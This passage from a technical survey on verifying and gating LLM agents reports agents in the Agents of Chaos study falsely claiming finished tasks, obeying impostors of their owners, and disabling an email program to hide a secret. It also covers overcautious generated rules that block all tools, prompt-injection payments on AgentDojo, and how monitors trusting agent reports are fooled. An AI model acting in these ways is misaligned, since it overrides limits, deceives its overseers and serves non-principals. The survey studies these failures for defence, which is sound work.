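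Yu and colleagues give more direct evidence about safety rules. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the retailer reached the final gate. One candidate turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could proceed. Another required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. Six of the 91 candidates from a larger model referred to an argument that the tool does not have.

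Ordinary code can detect such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. Other checks find different mistakes:

- **Contradictions.** *LTLGuard* (2026) tests whether any run can satisfy the translated formulas together. For "never approve", "no payment before approval" and "eventually pay", the answer is no, and the tool returns a small conflicting subset of the formulas.
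- **Excessive blocking.** Yu and colleagues replay the rules on logs of an agent without a gate. During development, this exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs.

Both methods can miss a rule that is consistent but too weak. For example, "Every payment eventually gets an approval" doesn't contradict or block anything, but it allows the assistant to pay before getting approval.

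A correct translation can also reproduce a weakness in the policy. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money an attacker had requested to a different account, because the policy allowed payments to any account in the transaction history. The same rule blocked a legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. Proving that the gate enforces this rule would not fix either problem.

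### Agents that leave the model

A proof about a workflow covers a real agent only if the agent cannot change the workflow. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) deliberately lets the agent change it. Each output of the language model is a program that calls tools, sets what the model will read next and starts the next turn. O'Connor proves that the model can set up any computable form of orchestration this way. No workflow graph exists before the run, and because the programs are unrestricted, no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they follow a given rule.

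The programs were mostly simple. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 used them mainly to combine tool calls and discard text it no longer needed, and no agent successfully delegated work to another. When O'Connor explicitly asked for sub-agents that work in parallel, GPT-5.4 produced a valid program in 9 of 24 trials. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22, so simple control flow may not remain typical.

An engineer can still cover such an agent's behavior with a model that allows every available tool call in any order. Few rules hold in a model this coarse unless a gate or the tools themselves enforce them. O'Connor's system supports this approach because the user decides which groups of potentially dangerous functions the programs may call.

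Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied agents with far fewer restrictions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access. The agents could install software and edit the files containing their own instructions. The study documents eleven cases of failure. It was exploratory, and the researchers deliberately tried to cause problems, so it cannot show how often such failures occur.

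Several cases would invalidate a typical model of a pipeline. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and in one case someone impersonated an owner. In the payment assistant, this could produce an *approve* event without a real approval. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its email program, an action that a modeller could easily have left out. Agents also reported completing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

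A monitor that accepts an agent's own reports as events would accept these false claims too. Yu and colleagues' gate records facts only from tool results and user messages. This excludes the agent's false reports, but an impostor writing from the user's account can still supply a false approval.
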